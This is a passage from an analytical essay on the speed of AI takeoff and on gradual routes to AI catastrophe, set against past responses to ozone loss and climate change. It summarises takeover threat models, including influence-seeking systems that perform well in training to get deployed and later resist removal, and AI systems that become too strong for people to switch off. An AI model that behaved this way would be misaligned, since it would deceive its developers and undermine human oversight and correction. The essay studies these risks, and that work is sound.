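A simple way to include this is to assume, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that labour and computing power are equally important, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the chips fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research output by only about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter only if r is above 2.

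| r | Ten doublings, labour alone | Ten doublings, experiments equally important |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 12 years | About 132 years |
| 1 | 5 years | About 37 years |
| 1.5 | About 2 years | About 9 years |
| 2 | Less than 2 years | 5 years |

The right-hand column still assumes six months for the first doubling. It is also too pessimistic in one respect, because companies keep buying chips. It's worth checking whether a published value of r already accounts for scarce computing power, because applying this correction to one that does would count the same obstacle twice.

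Human work can also slow research. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, the work would go at most ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once the company's AI model, Claude, was writing most of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power might matter more as other obstacles disappeared.

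Data may be another constraint. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. AI systems can presumably filter and rewrite text very quickly, but they can't get data any faster when it has to come from the outside world, such as the results of a clinical trial.

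Some economists hold that faster labour makes hardly any difference to the pace of AI progress unless the growth of computing power also accelerates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent events have refuted this strong version of the argument, because AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company without a matching acceleration in chips. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the constraint a little later, which he says was always the most believable version. That seems right, since a company can get a good deal more out of its existing chips by choosing experiments better, but only up to a point.

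### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that new abilities change the world only after people have turned them into products and organisations have rearranged their work around those products. This took decades with earlier technologies. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit them. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously, and the law often requires them to. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can limit what AI systems have the power to do, even as the systems become more capable.

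This is a strong argument about how fast AI will transform the economy, but it applies less to a system that becomes dangerous inside the company that built it, because AI developers adopt their own tools within days. Such a system would still need some way to affect the outside world, and slow adoption might deny it the access it needed to do the most harm. If catastrophe came gradually, as people handed over more and more control to AI, slow adoption would directly lengthen the warning time.

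In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new tests, including open-ended work that could not be checked automatically. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each answer, but this is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction. If AI remains unable to do such tasks, people will keep doing them at human speed, and the model of fully automated research will not apply.

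### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an updated estimate of about three and a half months for recent models, which is roughly tenfold growth each year.

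By the middle of 2026, the best models could handle tasks nearly as long as the longest METR could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements, with far longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially but were getting harder to measure.

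A steady doubling every four months would take a model from 16 hours to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little over two years. That would be very fast by ordinary standards, but it isn't evidence of takeoff. The feedback model predicts a constant doubling time when r is 1, and one would also expect a constant doubling time if people and chips were producing all the improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the time horizon exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it was completing at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

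A 33-fold gap does not by itself invalidate the forecasts, because it is only about five doublings. If the length of real tasks also doubled every four months, it would follow the same path as the benchmarks, about 20 months later. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is too short to be sure of a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the benchmarks will be a poor guide to how soon AI can do research unaided.

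### How much research AI now does

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much research they hand over to AI. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that in October agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

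Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those seven months, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at rather than from agents becoming more capable. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, but this measures activity, which can include work on bad ideas. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they sampled behind GPT-6 Astra, but said AI had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

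Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), instead measures the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by the time they would take a human, and Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings.

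Under Amdahl's law, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and gave no help with the rest. But Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the true effect could be much larger. The share of work that AI leads is a better guide to how close a company is to full automation than to how fast its research is going now.

Both companies' figures cover a period in which people set the priorities. In the feedback model, the doublings start only once people are no longer needed, so the figures can't show what would happen after full automation.

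### Is AI progress itself accelerating?

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far, after examining Anthropic's internal data. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader judgement that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of this acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

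Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. New chips account for part of the growth in capabilities, so doubling the overall rate requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times. Cotra points out that if this acceleration causes further acceleration, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

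The same arithmetic can support a more cautious conclusion. If doubling the rate of progress took ten times as much labour, much of the extra effort went into waiting for experiments and searching for harder discoveries. A second doubling could need another tenfold increase, or more. The parameter r is meant to indicate whether AI can supply that much extra labour before the returns run out, but a single doubling isn't enough evidence to determine this.

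Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also had no comparison group, because nobody can run the same company without AI.

The forum writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in a similar way in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's overall pace did not double twice. Anthropic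 may have got the same benefit from training reasoning models at scale, a year or so later than OpenAI.

Research by Epoch AI, the institute behind the ECI, supports the first part of this. It found that progress on three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist lacks, so its view deserves some extra weight. Still, a one-off gain from a new training method would leave progress faster than before without making it keep accelerating.

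Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages to show what the recent acceleration does and doesn't reveal. Better AI has to produce more research labour, more labour has to produce more research overall, and more research has to produce better AI. He now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. The link from labour to research also looks stronger to him, though limits on computing power could still weaken it. He has changed his mind only a little about how much the extra research improves AI. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should conclude that research produced more progress than expected, since something must explain the speed-up. He thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but says it "still could go either way". Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two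 to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could handle that.

### What the loss data add

OpenAI released a different kind of data in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports OpenAI's perplexity results going back to 2022. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training, called pretraining. A lower figure is better. Pachocki published the results partly so that companies could agree on limits based on them.

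*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This can't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. Writing on behalf of Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) similarly notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which models learn to solve science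 problems and write code.

Recent progress may also look more dramatic because the years before 2026 were slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep fall should level off once that backlog is used up. Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of text is small.

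Broader indexes of capability don't show the same break in trend. In early December METR hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Another year of data should show whether perplexity keeps falling, though by then it would be late to act on the answer. A continued fall would count against the backlog explanation.

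Such delays affect every measurement here. METR (2026) notes that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only after someone has built the more capable model, and that measuring AI's contribution requires separating out the effects of human research and computing power. The public finds out later still. According to Mowshowitz, the models Anthropic had released by November were consistent with one sudden jump and no other change of pace, and the continuing acceleration showed up only when METR included the unreleased ones. A company could therefore get warning of a takeoff months before the government that is supposed to regulate it.

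### Forecasts

Surveys have asked experts about the length of takeoff as well as its date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to its arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some were asked about the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years, and a majority of them thought there was at least a roughly even chance that it was broadly correct.

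Both surveys were conducted before AI did much AI research, and the respondents had no special knowledge of r. Still, the surveys show that a fast takeoff was a respectable minority view among experts in the early 2010s, and that the idea of strong feedback had wide support by 2023.

Most other forecasts give the date of a milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) said 2047.

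Forecasts of automated AI research are much earlier. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by Thomas Kwa, from February 2026, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on Claude's share of research and got a date near the end of 2027 for almost full automation. These dates differ from the Forecasting Research Institute's partly because the milestones differ, since AI could automate its own development long before it outperformed the best teachers and lawyers. To account for the remaining two decades, the panel would have to expect progress to slow sharply after research was automated, or expect automation to come much later than Todd does.

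Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI models reached 94% by September. Takeoff specialists made similar errors. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

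The institute's panel also answered in April and May, before most of the evidence on automated research came out, so its dates are probably too late. But Todd scored predictions about revenue and benchmarks, which are mostly evidence about when AI will be able to do research unaided. Davidson warns against treating earlier automation as proof of an explosion afterwards. If r is 0.8, research could become fully automated in 2027 and the ten doublings that follow could still take until 2040.

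## Checking for AI catastrophes that do not need a fast takeoff

If progress were slow and AI took until 2040 to become a thousand times as efficient, people would have more than a decade to adjust. They could still lose control within a week if by then they relied on AI for almost everything and it failed all at once. Or they could lose control so gradually that nobody could name the year it happened. AI could improve quickly or slowly, and either way the harm could be fast or slow, so there are four combinations to consider.

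| AI improves | Harm arrives | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Suddenly | One system far surpasses people within months and takes control |
| Fast | Gradually | Several systems take over industry within months, then slowly use up what people need to live |
| Slowly | Suddenly | After years of good service, the systems that run much of society fail or rebel together |
| Slowly | Gradually | People hand over work and decisions until they can't take them back |

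In the conventional picture, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls "decisive", a single system takes control within months. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which AI progresses quickly but the harm is gradual. Several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months and divide the world's industries between them. In the first year, people enjoy free food and housing. By the second year, they depend on factories that are too well defended for anyone to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out later. People lose the ability to prevent the harm while their lives are still improving, so its slow arrival gives them no extra time.

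### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano described both of the slow-progress combinations in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machines learn by trial and error, which works best when success is easy to measure. A computer can test thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick measurement would show if it had succeeded. Christiano therefore expects AI to make institutions much better at reaching measurable goals, including badly chosen ones. A police force might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors' wealth might grow on paper while AI advisers misled them about what they controlled.

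At first people would fix these problems by choosing better measures or banning the worst manipulation. Eventually the systems would become too complicated to repair without AI, and the AI doing the repairs would itself be pursuing some measurable goal. Millions of automated systems would then resist large reforms. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He doubts there would be a clear moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, since many really would be getting richer for a while.

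The point of no return would probably come when people could no longer judge for themselves whether repairs had worked. One warning sign might be a growing gap between official figures and independent checks. For example, if reported burglaries halved but door-to-door surveys found as many victims as before, the discrepancy would need investigating. This check works only while people still run the surveys and believe the results.

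The other scenario ends with a "bang". Developers keep the AI systems that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes has a reason to perform well, because that is how it gets deployed, so developers could select for influence-seeking without knowing it. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because influence would be useful for many different goals. But developers train AI through small adjustments, and might arrive at a system that honestly does its job before any system is sophisticated enough to pretend to.

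For years the influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. A few might fail visibly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would understand the danger in general terms, but reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning. If they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might cause a few systems to fail, the disruption would expose others to conditions they had not met in training, and the failures would spread. The remaining systems would be too capable for people to remove.

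In this case, society passes the point of no return once it could no longer recover if many AI systems failed together, which may be years before they fail. As with rabies, there may be no symptoms at that stage, but drills could reveal the problem. If a hospital can't run for a week with its AI switched off, or nobody at an electricity company remembers how to operate the grid by hand, the danger is already there.

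*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how such dependence could develop. It assumes that learning requires practice and some existing skill, and that people forget skills they don't use. In the model, people either keep their abilities or come to depend on AI, and both outcomes are stable. Once AI passes a critical level of capability, about 0.85 on the model's scale, the shift to dependence is abrupt and hard to reverse. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but there is some evidence that skills fade. The paper cites a study of doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 21% lower. A hospital could presumably retrain them, as long as it still had doctors who had learned without AI.

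Christiano thinks fast progress would make both scenarios worse, but wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years".

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop the assumption that any AI system seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. AI could weaken that dependence.

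In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If companies that let AI make their decisions can outcompete those that wait for human approval, owners will face pressure to remove the humans. Wages would then fall as a share of income, and most people would have less say over what the economy produced. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

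Harmful cultures have been limited so far because an ideology that destroys its followers soon has nobody to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues liken a government funded by taxes on AI profits to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. Automated police and soldiers would also make it much easier to put down a revolt.

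These changes would reinforce one another. If wages disappeared, the government could pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding it as a research priority. It could plausibly come when governments can fund themselves and suppress unrest without their citizens' help. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues on similar grounds that legislators must tax AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their people. If so, the deadline for acting falls while most people still have jobs and the bargaining power jobs give them, when the problem looks least urgent.

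The suggested warning signs include a falling share of income going to workers, more spending by AI systems without supervision, and laws too complex for people to follow. Wages could be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before automation is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies current AI use for cases where people act on a distorted picture of reality or against their own values. It suggests that teams of humans and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the AI distorted the teams' values, so human influence could weaken before fully autonomous systems arrived. Warning signs may be harder to spot in military uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people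 had already given up their authority.

### An accumulation of smaller harms

In the disempowerment scenario, institutions keep working efficiently but stop serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes institutions breaking down instead. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller AI harms makes society less resilient until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

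Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Criminals have learned to attack power grids through household devices. None of this threatens everyone's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, financial markets crash, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

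The point of no return could come before the cyberattack that people would remember, when society had become so fragile that some ordinary shock was bound to make it collapse. Kasirzadeh treats finding early signals as an open problem. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other ecosystems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, so one could watch whether markets, power grids and public trust were taking longer to recover from each crisis. But with only a few crises a decade, it would take a long time to be sure that recovery was slowing.

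### How far the comparison with warming goes

Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total may be irreversible. The comparison also works for disempowerment. One company replacing its accountants with AI doesn't disempower humanity, just as one coal plant doesn't wreck the climate. The company keeps the profit, while most of the harm falls on other people later. In both cases society comes to depend on the cause of the problem, so stopping gets harder every year.

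Competition could make AI harder to give up than coal. A country that closes its coal plants may pay more for electricity for a time, but one that keeps AI out of its army could lose a war. Clean energy is also now cheap enough in many places to replace fossil fuels without much persuasion, whereas the obvious substitute for AI labour is human labour, which becomes less competitive as AI improves. Trustworthy AI would be a closer equivalent to solar power, if developers could make it as cheap and capable as the alternatives.

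AI might be easier to regulate than fossil fuels in one respect, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, while fossil fuels come from thousands of mines and wells. That advantage shrinks once the models are in use everywhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs.

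Carbon dioxide doesn't react to climate policy, though oil companies lobby against it. Voters and courts can overrule those companies, and their lobbyists are no cleverer than anyone else, but AI systems that opposed a policy might be. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because the AI systems would be collectively stronger than people and wouldn't want them to reverse it. However, AI that remained trustworthy could help people design and carry out a response.

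Physics also limits warming, and gradual AI catastrophe has no settled counterpart to those limits. Fossil fuel is finite, the ocean heats slowly, and the temperature roughly levels off when emissions stop. But if every company stopped installing new AI, the systems already in place would keep making decisions, and people would keep forgetting how to make those decisions themselves. Property law and people's dislike of being ruled may keep human influence from falling below some level, but AI could weaken these social limits.

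Human influence is also much harder to measure than temperature, since governments can consult the same thermometer readings even when they disagree about climate policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence, but anyone using it must first decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

A gradual AI catastrophe could still be fast by climate standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Few researchers would put the probability that high. On that timeline, the catastrophe would be over before 2100, the endpoint of most climate projections.

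### Would people notice and stop it?

Tom Davidson applies the timing argument to AI itself in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if disempowerment is gradual, people will understand it much better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. He would therefore leave most work on it until later and concentrate now on AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, where the first clear sign may come too late.

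He also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest on their behalf. The few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and if so, they would have every reason to cooperate. He guesses that well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely to disempower all humans as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is to occur.

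Much of this is persuasive, but an extreme concentration of power could itself be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. In that case, even if Davidson is right about who ends up in control, the outcome would not be much better for everyone else. Formal power can also become ceremonial. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has little say over them. But people noticed when kings were losing that power, and England fought a civil war over it and executed Charles I.

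Davidson's argument depends on AI being either trustworthy or plainly hostile. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is slightly untrustworthy for many years. He thinks that state may be unstable, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem and would either solve it or sabotage the work. He then tries to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies invest less in truthfulness, and people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. A sensible minority objects, but it uses less AI and its share of the world's wealth shrinks. He found this case more convincing than he had expected.

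Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat people as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions, so the decline is unlikely to happen the same way everywhere.

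This is a fair criticism of scenarios where nobody fights back. But resistance often fails, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He also predicts serious conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out to it, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive. That conflict might stop the slide, or it might be the kind of crisis that sets off Christiano's cascade of failures.

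In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit replies to people who expect some institution to step in. When he says workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says the state will have less reason to care, they point to democratic culture, and when he raises the problems with culture, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but this would be a common-cause failure, in which all of these institutions weaken because they no longer need people. Kulveit accepts that the gradual scenario matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first.

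Climate change provides some evidence for each side. Scientists noticed the problem decades ago and people still haven't stopped it, although they have made the worst temperatures much less likely. Similar partial success with AI might be enough if human influence could recover later, but it would be worth much less if that influence kept declining by itself past some threshold.

### Does losing influence mean extinction?

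*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from the permanent disempowerment of people who survive, perhaps in large numbers and great comfort. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. Delegating decisions doesn't cause that by itself, since people let pilots, surgeons and civil servants decide for them while keeping the power to replace them.

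Kulveit and colleagues give two ways disempowerment could become deadly. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might find that other customers paid better and stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need about 0.8 trillion watts, roughly 4% of the energy the world uses now. A much richer economy could easily supply that. But farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land, and a growing AI economy might use that land for other things. If nobody with power wanted to set land aside for farming, everyone could starve even though feeding them would take only a small share of the economy's energy.

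For extinction to follow, AI systems or their owners would therefore also have to take or ruin what people need, so that no group anywhere could support itself. That seems quite possible if the systems are indifferent to people, but much less likely if humans still own them. Gradual disempowerment is a stronger reason to expect existential catastrophe than to expect extinction.

The accumulative scenario has a different gap, because it does not explain why the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild. Critics point out that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the way Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections explain how a collapse could spread, but most of the economies that Covid disrupted have recovered.

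### What remains of the contrast if takeoff is slow

If takeoff is slow, the simplest contrast, that warming gives people time to respond and AI gives them none, would no longer hold. People would still have less time to respond to AI, since a slow takeoff may last only five or ten years, while the worst warming is more than a century away.

A larger difference may be how well people could use the time. With warming, they know the remedy and can measure their progress, and the danger has an upper limit. With gradual AI harm, they might spend years arguing about whether anything was wrong, relying partly on advice from the AI systems in question. Ten years spent this way could be worth less than ten years of climate policy. If the slow build-up ended in a sudden failure, people would have almost no time to react, even though they had a long time to prepare.

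Specialists' views suggest these slower routes deserve serious attention. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming it did. On average, they gave a 16% probability to a superintelligence quickly taking over, 34% to Christiano's two scenarios together, 26% to wars and deliberate misuse, and the rest to other causes. The survey predates the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, which might now move some people towards the faster scenarios.

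## Estimating how long societies take to respond

People can prevent harm from an AI system only if they respond in less time than the system takes to become dangerous, whether that is months or ten years. A response has four stages: people detect the danger, agree on what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. The table gives dates for these stages in some well-documented cases. The detection date is that of the first clear warning by scientists or officials, which can come decades before most people notice any harm.

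| Case | Clear warning | Agreement | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 1989: limits begin; 1996: rich countries end most production of the main chemicals | Mid-1990s: the chemicals start to decline; about 2040 to 2066: expected recovery |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1992: UN convention; 2015: Paris Agreement | From 2005: Kyoto Protocol, carbon prices, larger subsidies | Lower projected warming, but no lasting fall in emissions by 2026 |
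| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020 | Early 2020: governments and companies fund trials | December 2020: mass vaccination begins | 2021: millions of deaths prevented |
| Preparing for the next pandemic | 2020 | May 2025: countries adopt a pandemic agreement | Weak spending in Britain and the United States | Unknown |
| AI, European law | April 2021: draft law | 2024: AI Act | 2025: first bans; December 2027 and August 2028: duties for high-risk systems | Unknown |
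| AI, worldwide limits | 2023 | None; several proposals | None | None |

The result depends heavily on the starting date. The engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was already warming the planet, according to the American Institute of Physics chronology *Timeline (Milestones)* (2025). Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* treats a 1965 US report as the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. Governments signed the UN climate convention 54 years after Callendar's argument and 27 years after the 1965 report. For AI, the table starts in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. One could also start the AI count in 1965, when I. J. Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines, but Good had no such machine to study.

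### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina linked ozone loss to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers then used in spray cans and refrigerators. The UN had a plan of action by 1977, and in 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* describes the convention as the first major global treaty to take precautions before the environmental effects were evident. The convention set no limits on production. Governments agreed to those two years later in the Montreal Protocol, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

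The ozone hole probably did more to strengthen the Montreal Protocol than to produce it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody had yet established its cause. The original protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which wouldn't have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In one of the best historical examples of course correction, governments tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992, once scientists had shown that CFCs were responsible for the hole.

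Getting from the warning to a decline in the chemicals took roughly 20 years. The ozone layer will take much longer to recover, because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. If countries keep complying, UNEP expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals used to make other products could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

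The ozone hole in any single year can mislead readers about how well the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and reports that it would have been even larger without the treaty.

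Ozone depletion was in some ways an easier problem than climate change. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. They found substitutes that customers barely noticed, and the switch did not require redesigning the world's power stations.

### Climate treaties

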